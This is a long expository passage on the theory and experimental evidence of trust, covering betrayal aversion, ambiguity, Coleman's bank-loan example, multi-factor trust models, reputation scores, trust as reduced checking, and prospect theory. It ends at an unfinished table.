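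Some of this spread is probably noise, since anyone who answers two similar questions a little carelessly will appear to prefer one risk or the other. But in a follow-up with 71 people, those who were more averse to betrayal when playing for gains also tended to be more averse when playing for losses, which careless answers would not explain. The 56 students had all played trust games before, and Aimone and colleagues suspect that this had reduced their fear of betrayal.

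The students also chose among seven ordinary gambles. Those who picked safer gambles asked for better odds in the shared lottery, but not in the trust game, and they were no more averse to betrayal than the others. Betrayal aversion therefore seems distinct from ordinary risk aversion. Both may still affect how trusting people say they are, since *On the economics and biology of trust* reports that measures of each predict answers to survey questions about trust.

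### Unknown odds

Deciders in the original experiment answered without knowing the real probability. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, and people often dislike it. A trustor may feel she knows even less about strangers' honesty than about a number in a sealed envelope. If so, her high threshold could be a reaction to unknown odds.

Bohnet and colleagues argued that disliking ambiguity should not change a trustor's threshold. When she asks herself whether she would accept a 40 percent chance, she is considering a known chance of 40 percent, however unsure she is that the real figure will be 40.

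Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, accept that this holds for people who obey expected utility, but doubt that it holds for most people. It holds only if the trustor considers each possible probability separately. But she has to commit to one number in advance, and may instead think about how likely she is overall to end up with 15, 10 or 8 dollars.

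Suppose she believes the real probability is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If she answers 0.3, she always gambles and has a 50 percent chance of ending up with $8. If she answers 0.5, that chance falls to 27 percent, while her average winnings fall only from $11.50 to $11.47. Someone who gives extra weight to an unknown chance of a bad result could easily prefer to answer 0.5, even if she isn't thinking about betrayal. Her answers for the trust game and the shared lottery will then differ if she has different beliefs about the real probability in each, or feels less sure of it in one.

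Li and colleagues tested this with 248 students in Rotterdam, who each bet on one kind of uncertain event with three possible results. One group bet on whether a card would be marked A, B or C, without knowing the mix of letters in the deck. Another bet on which of three snacks a partner would choose. A third bet on which of three ways a partner would split the money in a trust game.

For each result and each pair of results, the researchers found the known chance of winning 15 euros that a student liked as much as a bet paying 15 euros if that result, or either one of the pair, occurred. If a student is neutral about ambiguity, her chances for one result and for the other two together should add up to 1. The average sums were 0.93 for the cards, 0.99 for the snacks and 1.05 for the trust game, and only the sum for the cards was significantly different from 1. So students disliked betting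 on an unknown deck but not on an unknown person, and they were as willing to bet on a partner who could be selfish as on one choosing a snack.

One weakness of this test is that some of the bets paid out when the partner was selfish. A student who wins 15 euros because her partner was selfish has hardly been betrayed, so averaging over all the bets may hide some betrayal aversion.

Misunderstanding is another possible explanation, because the procedure is hard to follow. Polipciuc (2022), in *Group identity and betrayal*, ran two experiments and told deciders in both the trust game and the shared lottery that their odds came from real trustees' choices. In the first experiment, only 65 of 173 deciders answered the comprehension questions with at most a minor mistake. Those 65 asked for average odds of 61 percent in the trust game and 53 percent in the shared lottery, a difference that narrowly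 missed statistical significance. In the second experiment, staff explained the task until everybody had answered correctly, and the averages were 58 and 62 percent, so deciders no longer asked for better odds in the trust game.

Confusion cannot easily explain the original result, since Bohnet and Zeckhauser also gave a quiz and corrected every mistake before continuing. Polipciuc's students had little reason to think hard, because she paid them in raffle tickets that gave them a 2 or 3 percent chance of winning a 100-euro voucher.

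### Separating the motives for trust

Polipciuc's review of earlier experiments concluded that most of those that kept the odds equal, and told participants so, found no significant role for betrayal aversion. The best evidence that the effect is real comes from one of the exceptions, Aimone and Houser's *What you don't know won't hurt you* (2012). They kept the probability of betrayal the same and varied whether a trustor could find out that her own partner had betrayed her. When she could, investment fell by about a third. Given the option, 46 percent of trustors chose not to know. Dislike of unknown odds cannot explain these results, because not knowing whether her own partner betrayed her does not improve a trustor's odds.

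The trustee's intentions seem to matter too. Polipciuc describes an experiment by Butler and Miller in which betrayal aversion vanished or reversed when trustors knew that trustees were unaware of the consequences of their choices.

Hiding betrayal from people can backfire, though. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, Aimone and Houser (2011) looked for a social benefit of betrayal aversion. According to a later summary by Aimone and colleagues, trustees betrayed more often when trustors could not find out, and trust then collapsed. Trustees may refrain from betrayal partly because they know it hurts.

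In *Decomposing Trust*, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) set out to measure several motives in the same people. Under the plan that Engelmann (2019) registered, about 200 participants would play an ordinary trust game, then repeat the trustor's decision with an urn in place of the trustee, once for every possible mix of good and bad outcomes in the urn. In some rounds, the urn would hold the other participants' real choices, and the second player's payoff would go to the person whose choice was drawn, so betrayal would be possible. In other rounds, the payoff would go to somebody else, which removes betrayal, or to nobody, which also removes concern for another person's payoff. A further task would remove risk by replacing the gamble with its average payoff.

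Engelmann and colleagues found that beliefs about repayment strongly affect trust, and that other motives matter only when those beliefs are optimistic enough. Polipciuc, citing an earlier communication from the team, adds that betrayal aversion separately affected trust only when people expected more honesty than they usually do. This makes some sense, because a trustor who expects to lose her money already has a reason to keep it.

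The gap in thresholds under Bohnet and Zeckhauser's procedure is fairly well established, but much of it may come from unknown odds and the way people handle a complicated question. The evidence is better that people dislike learning that someone has betrayed them, though it is doubtful that this dislike often decides whether they trust a stranger.

### Too little trust and too much

Judged by average winnings, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors trusted too little. On average they wanted a 54 percent chance of a good outcome before trusting, although 29 percent was enough to break even. Over half of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's players trusted too much by the same standard. They handed over $5 for a 46 percent chance of getting $10 back, which is worth $4.60 on average, an expected loss of 40 cents.

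Players trusted the stranger more often than they took the lottery only when the odds were poor. When Fetchenhauer and Dunning raised the chance of success from 46 to 80 percent, the share of players who took the lottery rose from 29 to 78 percent, while the share who trusted rose from 54 to 70 percent. The experiment had only 75 players, too few to establish whether the rise in trust was real, but better odds clearly affected gambling more than trusting.

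Li and colleagues found something similar when the odds were unknown. The students in their study distinguished less sharply between likely and unlikely results in the trust game than with cards or snacks. If people treat good and bad odds as more alike when a person is involved, they will tend to prefer the person when the odds are poor and the lottery when the odds are good.

The form of the question also matters. A trustor who has to say yes or no to one particular stranger may feel obliged to say yes, whereas one who names a minimum probability for a pool of strangers can set it high without turning anyone down. Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe another of their experiments that fits this explanation. Over 60 percent of players trusted when told that they already had a partner, compared with about 35 percent when told that they would be assigned one only if they handed over their money.

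The two experiments also differed in what the trustee got if the trustor refused, which was 10 dollars in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game and nothing in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's. This probably matters little, because Dunning and colleagues found no drop in trust when the trustee also started with money. In an experiment by Bolton and Ockenfels, which Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite, 46 percent of people preferred a 50–50 bet to a sure sum when taking the sure sum left another person with nothing, and 48 percent did when it left both people with the same amount.

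Both findings can come from the same person. Add g, the discomfort of refusing a stranger, to the equation for betrayal. The trustor should hand over her money when the probability p of repayment satisfies

p > (s + b − g)/(1 + b).

Suppose a sure 5 dollars is again worth 0.62 to her, and betrayal lowers her utility by 0.3. She would take a lottery with a 62 percent chance of winning. If she can name her terms in advance, refusing has no downside, so g is 0 and she requires a 71 percent chance that a stranger is trustworthy. If a particular stranger is waiting for her answer and g is 0.35, her threshold drops to 44 percent, which is lower than her threshold for the lottery, so she trusts the stranger at 46 percent.

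This equation has two unknown parameters, so it is even easier to fit to any result than the earlier one, which had only g. To test it, researchers would have to ask the same people for both a threshold and a yes-or-no answer at stated odds, changing only whether the participants already had a partner.

Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) revisited the dispute in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* According to the University of Cologne, where Fetchenhauer works, the team concluded from two studies that "principled trustfulness" may matter more for trust than the fear of betrayal. That seems right when one person asks another directly. When people set their terms beforehand, as a bank does when it writes its lending rules, they are under less pressure to say yes, and caution may matter more.

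### When the trustee is a machine

If a trustor thinks a machine has no intentions or feelings, she has no reason to feel betrayed by it or to feel rude when she refuses it. Both b and g should then shrink towards zero, and she should treat the machine much like a lottery with the same odds. She also has less reason to send money out of generosity, since a machine has no use for it.

Early experiments used computers that only drew the outcome at random. Li and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Houser and others that found no difference between trusting people and depending on such a computer. This is more evidence against a strong aversion to betrayal, but it is weak evidence about AI systems that hold conversations and appear to make choices.

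In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used a chatbot, a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the trustee in a trust game with real stakes. They recruited 400 people in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and told them they were talking to an AI. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a human name, wrote informally, varied its response time and showed warmth, while the plainest had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. After the conversation, each participant decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

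People rated the most humanlike version of the chatbot about 0.4 points more humanlike than the plainest version on a five-point scale, and wrote more messages to it. Yet they entrusted almost the same number of points to both versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change either, which may be why trust did not. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that some humanlike features raised reported trust among Brazilian participants and lowered it among Japanese participants. These country differences are only suggestive, because about 100 people in each country used each version.

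The experiment compared chatbots only with one another, so it cannot show whether people trust a machine more or less than a person. It also did not separate fear of betrayal from doubt that the chatbot would return anything. A more direct test would tell people that a program repays 46 percent of the time, and also offer them a person and a lottery with the same odds.

It is also hard to know whether people think a chatbot can intend anything. In an earlier survey by the same team, 75 percent of 1,100 users in ten countries rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when asked. When they described in their own words what made it seem human or not, fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed and how fast the chatbot replied.

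People may feel betrayed by a machine even if they don't think it has a mind. Aimone and colleagues describe a study by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With the first airbag, the risk of dying in a serious accident was 2 percent. With the second, it was 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag would kill someone who would otherwise have survived. Some people prefer the first car, even though the risk of death is about half as high in the second. Koehler and Gershoff explain this as a reaction to betrayal, because the airbag causes the harm it was meant to prevent.

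This is hard to reconcile with Butler and Miller's finding that betrayal aversion disappeared once the trustee could not have meant any harm. Perhaps people have a separate dislike of protective devices that injure them, which resembles betrayal aversion but does not depend on intentions. Or they may blame the people behind the device. If a diagnostic program fails a patient, she could feel betrayed by the company that sold it or the hospital that chose it, even if she sees the program as only a tool.

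## The shipowner's loan: is trust a subjective probability?

Obligation and the fear of betrayal both change how a trustor values the outcomes of a bet. Separately, economists, sociologists and philosophers disagree about whether trusting someone is a bet at all.

Coleman took his best-known example from Joseph Wechsberg's book *The Merchant Bankers*. One Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and asked for £200,000 within half an hour. A shipyard in Amsterdam had repaired one of his ships and would not release it without payment, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager of the bank's Norwegian department telexed a bank in Amsterdam to ask it to pay the yard, and that bank confirmed the payment within three minutes, before anybody had signed anything. The money went straight to the yard, so the shipowner could not spend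 it on something else, but he could still fail to repay it.

Coleman reads the loan as a bet that follows his trust inequality. The manager was weighing a possible loss of £200,000 against profit on the shipowner's future business, which he could only guess at. If he guessed £10,000, for example, the odds of repayment had to be better than 20 to 1, or a probability above about 95 percent. The manager similarly described such decisions to Wechsberg as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity: Will it work out?"

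On this account, a trustor looks for information to move her estimate well above or below the threshold. A manager who needs a 95 percent chance of repayment has good reason to ask around if he puts the chance at 96 percent, but can approve the loan over the telephone if he puts it at 99.9 percent.

The Amsterdam bank was also betting, but on Hambros, which would owe it the money even if the shipowner defaulted. Coleman calls an intermediary in this position a guarantor. An adviser only vouches for someone, and loses only credibility if he is wrong. In another of Coleman's examples, a neighbour acted as an adviser. A farmer's hay baler had broken down with rain on the way, and the neighbour fetched a second farmer, who had never met the first. On the neighbour's word, the second farmer baled the whole field and asked only for the cost of his fuel.

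### Is the word redundant?

The sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed a similar definition in 1988, which Furlong quotes at length. Gambetta defines trust as a particular level of the subjective probability that someone will perform a certain action. The trustor forms this estimate before she can check on the action, and it affects her own actions. When she calls someone trustworthy, she means the probability is high enough for her to consider cooperating with him.

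Gambetta defines trust as a belief, whereas Coleman writes about placing trust, which is an act. Suppose the manager had thought repayment 90 percent likely but still refused the loan. By Gambetta's definition he trusted the shipowner a fair amount, though too little for a loan of this size, while in Coleman's terms he placed no trust in him.

In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, the economist Williamson (1993) accepted this kind of calculation but objected to calling it trust. He thought Hambros made the loan because it knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business from him. In his view, adding that the manager trusted the shipowner explains nothing. He called talk of trust in this kind of commerce "redundant at best" and possibly misleading, because it suggests something warmer than calculation. He worried that people who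 believed such dealings involved that warmth would be easy to exploit.

Williamson treated neighbourly help the same way. If unpaid help is efficient and neighbours withhold it from anyone who does not return it, each has a selfish reason to give it. He reserved the word "trust" for relations between family, friends and lovers, in which people do not monitor each other, tend to excuse lapses, and take the relationship as a whole or not at all.

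Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, agrees that the word "trust" is redundant under Coleman's and Gambetta's definitions, even if the manager had followed his gut, because a bet made on a hunch is still a bet. But Cohen also notes that Williamson never estimated what Hambros could expect to earn. The loan is consistent with careful calculation, but that doesn't show that anyone calculated.

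Coleman and Williamson would predict the same loan from the same facts, so they disagree so far only about what to call it. Their disagreement becomes substantive if trust includes something that the probability leaves out.

### Two contractors with the same odds

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue that a trustor arrives at a subjective probability through more specific beliefs, and that these beliefs affect what she should do. They concede that if trust were only a probability, Williamson would be right to drop the word.

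She has to believe that the trustee is competent, that he intends to do the task and that he will not change his mind. It helps if he is confident in his own ability, since it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself. She must also think that she needs him, or is at least better off relying on him. Besides these beliefs about the trustee and her relation to him, she needs beliefs about the circumstances, such as whether he will get the opportunity to act and whether anything will interfere.

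These beliefs determine which information is relevant. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine an anxious father asking about a young man who is taking his daughter home. The father wants to know about the young man's character and upbringing, not his artistic talent or the colour of his car. A Bayesian could define relevant evidence as evidence whose likelihood ratio differs from 1, but the father would still need some idea of what makes people behave well before he could tell which evidence meets that definition.

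To turn the beliefs into a degree of trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply them:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness.

Each factor is the trustor's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the condition holds. Willingness is itself the product of intention and persistence.

Suppose a company is considering two contractors for the same job. One is a keen novice, and the other is an experienced builder with better-paid work elsewhere.

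| | Opportunity | Ability | Willingness | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen novice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Busy expert | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

Training that raises the novice's ability to 0.9 lifts the company's trust in him to 0.729, but even perfect training would lift its trust in the expert only to 0.45. A bonus raises trust in the expert a lot and trust in the novice only a little. If opportunity were the weak factor, the company should instead improve the circumstances, for example by making sure that the materials arrive on time.

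An economist can account for all of this by treating hiring, training first, and paying a bonus as separate options, each with its own probability of success. But to assign those probabilities, she needs to know where the 0.405 comes from. The argument therefore succeeds against anyone who treats trust as one number, but it does not refute expected utility theory.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also say that some people would decide differently about the two contractors even if no remedy were available. Someone might accept the risk that a partner she trusts will fail at a hard task, yet refuse an equal risk that an unreliable partner will fail at an easy one. They offer no data, but betrayal aversion would produce this preference.

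Suppose success is worth 1 to the company's owner and failure 0, and a contractor's unwillingness subtracts a further 0.48, roughly the loss from betrayal implied by Bohnet and Zeckhauser's averages. The novice has a 10 percent chance of being unwilling, so hiring him is worth 0.405 − 0.048, or 0.357. The expert has a 50 percent chance, so hiring him is worth only 0.165. If hiring neither is worth 0.3, she should hire the novice and turn down the expert, although both have the same chance of finishing the job. This choice is consistent with expected utility theory, because being let down on purpose is a different outcome from being let down by accident. The weakness of this account is that the evidence for betrayal aversion is mixed.

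The formula produces a single number, which Castelfranchi and Falcone objected to, so its value lies in keeping the factors visible beside the result. It also assumes that the factors are independent, but people are often more willing to do what they are good at. In the extreme case where half of all contractors are both able and willing, the other half are neither, and opportunity is certain, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true chance of success is 0.5. The correct calculation multiplies the probability that someone is able by the probability that he is willing *given* that he is able, but few trustors could say what that second probability is. Castelfranchi and Falcone also remark that a capable person can create his own opportunities, which suggests that opportunity depends partly on ability.

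Their model does conflict with expected utility in one respect. It lets a trustor set a limit on acceptable damage and refuse any risk of exceeding it, however small that risk and however large the possible gain. The two approaches agree about the £200,000 loan, but with such a limit the Hambros manager would refuse every loan that could ruin the bank, while by Coleman's rule he should accept one if the odds were good enough.

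### Trust scores in software

Computer scientists had a practical reason to want a number, because a program that deals with many strangers has to choose among them. Stephen Marsh made one of the first attempts in a doctoral thesis of 1994, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*. He gave trust a value between −1 and 1, with negative values for distrust. An agent's trust in a partner for a particular task was

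utility of the task × importance of the task × general trust in the partner,

and the agent cooperated if the result was higher than

perceived risk × importance ÷ (perceived competence + general trust).

Suppose the utility is 0.8, the importance 0.9 and the general trust 0.7, so trust for this task is 0.504. With a perceived risk of 0.5 and a competence of 0.8, the threshold is 0.3 and the agent cooperates. If competence drops to 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.56 and the agent refuses. Marsh had thus separated competence from trust in a way that could change the decision, six years before Castelfranchi and Falcone's critique. But he had no strong reason for combining the quantities this way. His values are also not probabilities, so nobody could check a trust of 0.504 against a partner's record to see whether it was too high.

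Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail's beta reputation system of 2002 avoids this problem. After r good dealings and s bad ones, a seller's score is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A seller with 8 good dealings and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, and a new seller scores 0.5. The formula is Bayes' rule for someone who starts out thinking every rate of honesty from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The score is her probability that the next dealing will go well, and she can check it against what happens.

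Castelfranchi and Falcone complained, in part, that economists treat subjective probability as a magic number with no explanation behind it. The beta score meets this objection because anyone can trace it to a record. But it doesn't solve the problem of their two contractors, since a parcel broken by the seller's bad packing and one that never arrives because he is a crook each add 1 to s. A seller can also earn a high score by selling cheap items and then cheat on an expensive one.

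Jøsang developed a further refinement in what he called subjective logic, which splits the record into three parts that add up to 1:

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The ordinary score is belief plus half the uncertainty. Three sellers can have the same score for very different reasons.

| Good dealings | Bad dealings | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score | Score after one more bad dealing |
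|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 74 | 24 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

A buyer who requires a score of 0.65 should be willing to buy from any of them. If she can place one small trial order first, a trial is worthwhile only with the newest seller, because only his score could fall below 0.65 after one bad result. So even an ideal Bayesian should treat sellers with equal probabilities differently when she may learn more before buying.

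An ideal Bayesian buyer who has to decide now, and cannot learn anything first, ignores the uncertainty term. A buyer who dislikes ambiguity would still prefer the seller with 98 dealings. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of buyer apart by offering them this choice.

In these systems, a program estimates how far it can trust somebody else. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Min Chen and colleagues (2018), describes an early example of a robot that estimates how far a person trusts it. The robot cleared a table of plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass, and its human partner could step in at any moment to take an object away. The robot could not observe trust directly, so it inferred trust from when people stepped in, and it planned several moves ahead. It tended to start with the bottles, which would do no harm if dropped, and to leave the glass until its partner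 had seen it succeed.

Chen's team tested the planner on 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, and human-robot pairs performed better with it than with a planner that ignored trust. The concept of trust is clearly not redundant here, because a robot predicts its partner's behaviour less well without it. The researchers also found signs that a robot should not simply maximise trust. If the robot often breaks glasses, the team does better when the person steps in. However, "trust" in the model stands for whatever makes people less likely to intervene, which might be nothing more than their subjective probability that the robot will succeed.

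### Goodwill and commitment

Many philosophers think that even a complete set of beliefs about someone's reliability would fall short of trust. The usual starting point is Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, which uses the possibility of betrayal to separate trust from mere reliance (Kearns 2022, *Contextual Trust*). Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, could set their clocks by his daily walk. Had he slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his habits and not on any goodwill towards them.

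According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, a trustworthy person must clearly be competent and willing. Philosophers disagree about whether he must also have the right motive, such as caring about the person who trusts him. The shipowner might repay because he is honest, or because he will need the bank again. Whether the second case counts as trust is a matter of definition, but the motive affects what the manager should expect. News that the shipowner is about to retire makes repayment much less likely if he only wanted future loans, but hardly less likely if he is honest.

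Therapeutic trust, as philosophers call it, is a harder case for Gambetta's definition. Kearns describes parents who lend a teenager the family car while half expecting him to let them down, because they hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. A shopkeeper may hire a former petty criminal with no record of reliability to draw him back into the community. Neither trustor needs to think it highly probable that this particular act will go well.

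Treating trust as a bet can still account for such cases if the parents count a more responsible son as part of their gain. They should also use the probability that he will behave *if they trust him*, which may be higher than the one they would have assigned beforehand. Castelfranchi and Falcone make the related point that being trusted can give someone a reason to live up to that trust. But an economist needs separate evidence of how much the parents value their son's character, as with the discomfort of refusing a stranger.

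Cohen tries to keep both trust and calculation in his account. By his definition, a trustor relies on another person's commitment to do something. The commitment may be a promise, or it may come with a role, as when a taxi driver takes a passenger or a doctor treats a patient. It creates a moral obligation, so someone who breaks it betrays the trustor.

The trustor may have thoroughly calculating reasons for relying on the commitment. A firm can study its suppliers' records, choose the one it expects to be most profitable, allow a few spare days in case of delay, and still trust that supplier. But according to Cohen, the firm is not trusting the supplier to the extent that it relies on a contract that would compel delivery or on monitoring the work.

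Cohen acknowledges that an observer cannot tell such a firm from one that is merely betting on the supplier's desire for profit, because neither has a contract and both are waiting for the same delivery. The firms differ in what they are relying on, so he suggests finding firms that have given up contracts and monitoring, and interviewing them about why they did so.

A change in prices would be another way to test whether Cohen's distinction affects firms' behaviour. Suppose the supplier could now earn more by selling the goods to someone else. A firm that relied on his desire for profit should start looking for protection, while one that relied on his word has less reason to. If both kinds of firm reacted alike, the distinction would make no difference to their behaviour, though it might still affect how wronged they felt.

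### Risks that nobody can price

Many writers follow the economist Frank Knight in using "risk" when the odds are known and "uncertainty" when they are not. Möllering surveyed the two decades of debate after Williamson's article, analysing 432 publications, and found that uncertainty in Knight's sense had become one of the central issues.

James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, uses the distinction between risk and uncertainty to argue that someone can calculate and still trust. If the trustor knew every risk, she could design safeguards that gave the trustee more to gain from honesty than from betrayal. Under uncertainty, she does not know what to guard against, so however carefully she calculates, she also has to rely on his moral character, and he can let her down. *Trust under bounded rationality* similarly argues that trust would be just another name for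 risk if people's ability to reason had no limits.

A strict Bayesian holds that she can assign a probability to any risk, including "he will do something I haven't thought of". Furlong therefore contrasts "Bayesian trust", which a single probability captures completely, with trust as a shared social norm.

One of his examples is a game between two traders. If both are honest they get 20 each, and if both cheat they get 10 each. If only one cheats, he gets 15 and his victim gets 5. A trader does better by being honest if she thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be honest. But the other trader's choice depends on what he expects from her, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him, and so on. It is stable for everyone to be honest and also for everyone to cheat, so two towns with identical payoffs could end up in opposite states.

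A rule that everyone knows can get the traders out of this circle, which more computing power cannot do. Drivers at a crossroads rely on such a rule when they give way to traffic from the right. Each trader still ends up with a probability that the other will be honest, and it may be perfectly accurate, but the town's norm explains it. Someone who wants to improve trade in the dishonest town has to change what people expect of each other, and she cannot work out how to do that just from knowing that p is low.

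Craswell (1993), in *On the Uses of "Trust"*, thinks an economist can disregard what people are thinking. People may believe they act for other reasons, but if they always do what a calculating person would do, the calculative theory is simpler. He also sees no need for Williamson's exception for friends and lovers. An outsider can describe a marriage *as if* both partners had calculated every action, without suggesting that they should.

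The argument depends on people always acting as a calculating person would, but many players in the 5-dollar trust game did not. An economist can make the theory fit their behaviour again by assuming that people dislike refusing a stranger, but the theory then loses some of its simplicity, which was its main advantage. A theory that fits only people's present behaviour may also fail when circumstances change. For example, an analyst who knows that the novice and the expert each succeed 40 percent of the time can describe their present performance accurately but still not know which of them would respond to a bonus.

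The sociologist Karpik makes a different criticism, that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement. Two parties can calculate only if they see the same facts and agree on how to weigh them, and he doubts that these conditions are as common in business as Williamson assumes. The Hambros manager had half an hour, incomplete information and a client he knew. His "mathematical equation" may have been mostly a judgement about the client, which he then described in the language of banking.

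### Trust as less checking

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that one agent trusts another to the extent that it stops checking what the other does. This definition is meant to avoid two problems. The first is that other people can only infer trust if it is a state of mind. The second is that trust cannot explain why people cooperate if it is simply cooperation, as many game theorists have assumed. The definition draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust saves people the effort of working out everything that could go wrong.

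Perret and colleagues study pairs of agents who meet repeatedly and choose each time whether to cooperate or defect. In most models of this kind, each agent can see what the other did without any loss. In this model, checking reduces the agent's payoff. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, requires a check in every round. The trust-based strategy starts as tit-for-tat, but once the partner has cooperated often enough, it cooperates unconditionally and checks only occasionally. If it catches the partner defecting, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

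Suppose the agents meet 100 times, and each gains 1 point per round of mutual cooperation and loses 0.1 points each time it checks on the other. Two tit-for-tat players, who check every round, earn 90 points each. Two trusting players who check the first five rounds, and one round in ten after that, earn about 98.6 each.

The model also includes a cheat that cooperates until its partner stops checking regularly and then defects, like the online seller who earns a good score on cheap goods. If the cheat earns 1.5 points for each round of cheating, it cheats undetected for about ten rounds and finishes with about 19.5 points, far fewer than it would have earned by staying honest. If its victim loses half a point each round she is cheated, she ends up about 9 points down, mostly from the points she spends on checks after catching it. Trust is therefore profitable only where such cheats are rare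 enough.

Perret and colleagues let the strategies compete in a simulated population in which agents tend to copy whoever is doing well. Trust evolved in a wide range of games. It increased cooperation most when the temptation to defect was large, and least in coordination games, where each agent wants to cooperate as long as the other does. But when agents sometimes defected by accident, trust helped in coordination games too. An agent that isn't checking misses most accidents, whereas two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating after a single mistake. These results explain why a habit of not checking might be beneficial, but because the agents were simulated, they don't show whether people have the habit for that reason.

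The definition is convenient for decision support, because a hospital can count how often a doctor looks at the scan herself before she accepts a program's reading. It also distinguishes a doctor who checks every case from one who checks none, even if both follow the program equally often. But the count measures reliance, and staff who are short of time may skip checks on a program they distrust. The hospital could test for this by making checks quick and easy for a few weeks. If staff start checking again, time was the problem, and if they don't, they probably trust the program.

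## Choices between gambles: expected utility and prospect theory

Coleman's trust inequality assumes that people choose between gambles by maximizing expected utility. Many do not, even when they know the exact odds and nobody can betray them.

### Two choices that no utility function fits

The economist Maurice Allais published the classic demonstration in 1953. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used smaller sums in 1979, when a typical Israeli household took home about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month.

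| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 2,400 for sure |
| Second choice | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing |

Most people prefer B in the first choice and A in the second. If they maximise expected utility, the first answer means that

U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400) + 0.01 × U(0).

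Subtracting 0.66 × U(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34 × U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.01 × U(0).

The second answer means that

0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.67 × U(0) > 0.34 × U(2,400) + 0.66 × U(0),

and subtracting 0.66 × U(0) gives

0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.01 × U(0) > 0.34 × U(2,400).

This is the opposite of the first result. Even a strong dislike of risk cannot explain the two answers together, because the algebra holds for any utility function.

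Suppose a person chooses twice between gambles A and B, each settled by drawing one of 100 raffle tickets. Under either gamble, 66 of the tickets pay 2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. For each gamble, the other 34 tickets pay the same in both choices. Expected utility theory requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common, a rule called the independence axiom, so someone who prefers B in one choice should prefer it in the other. People break this rule, though it may still be good advice.

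Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example raises a similar problem for subjective probabilities. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of subjective probabilities fits both preferences. People seem to dislike ambiguity itself, at least with urns and cards.

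### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe such choices, and revised it in 1992. In their theory, a person judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what she has now, instead of looking at her total wealth. The value of a gain or loss of x dollars is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that losing $10 hurts more than twice as much as winning $10 pleases.

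The person also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1 percent chance of a gain then counts as 5.5 percent, and a 99 percent chance as only 91 percent. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students, so they are best treated as typical values.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example of choosing between $100 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $130. The gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × $130, or $104, so someone who maximises their average winnings takes it. In prospect theory, the 80 percent chance has a weight of 0.607 and $130 has a value of 72.5, so the gamble has a value of 44.0. The sure $100 has a value of 57.5, so someone who chooses as prospect theory predicts takes the $100. To that person,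 the gamble is worth about as much as $74 in cash.

When a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version weights each one by w of the probability of getting at least that much, minus w of the probability of getting more. This explains the Allais answers. Going from a 99 percent chance of winning something to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight, about 17 times as much as going from 33 to 34 percent. With the formulas above, the sure 2,400 scores 943 against 871 in the first choice, and option A scores 327 against 320 in the second.

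Prospect theory also predicts what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. The table compares the average value of four gambles with the sure sum that a person with the 1992 parameters would consider just as good or bad.

| Gamble | Average value | Equivalent sure sum | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
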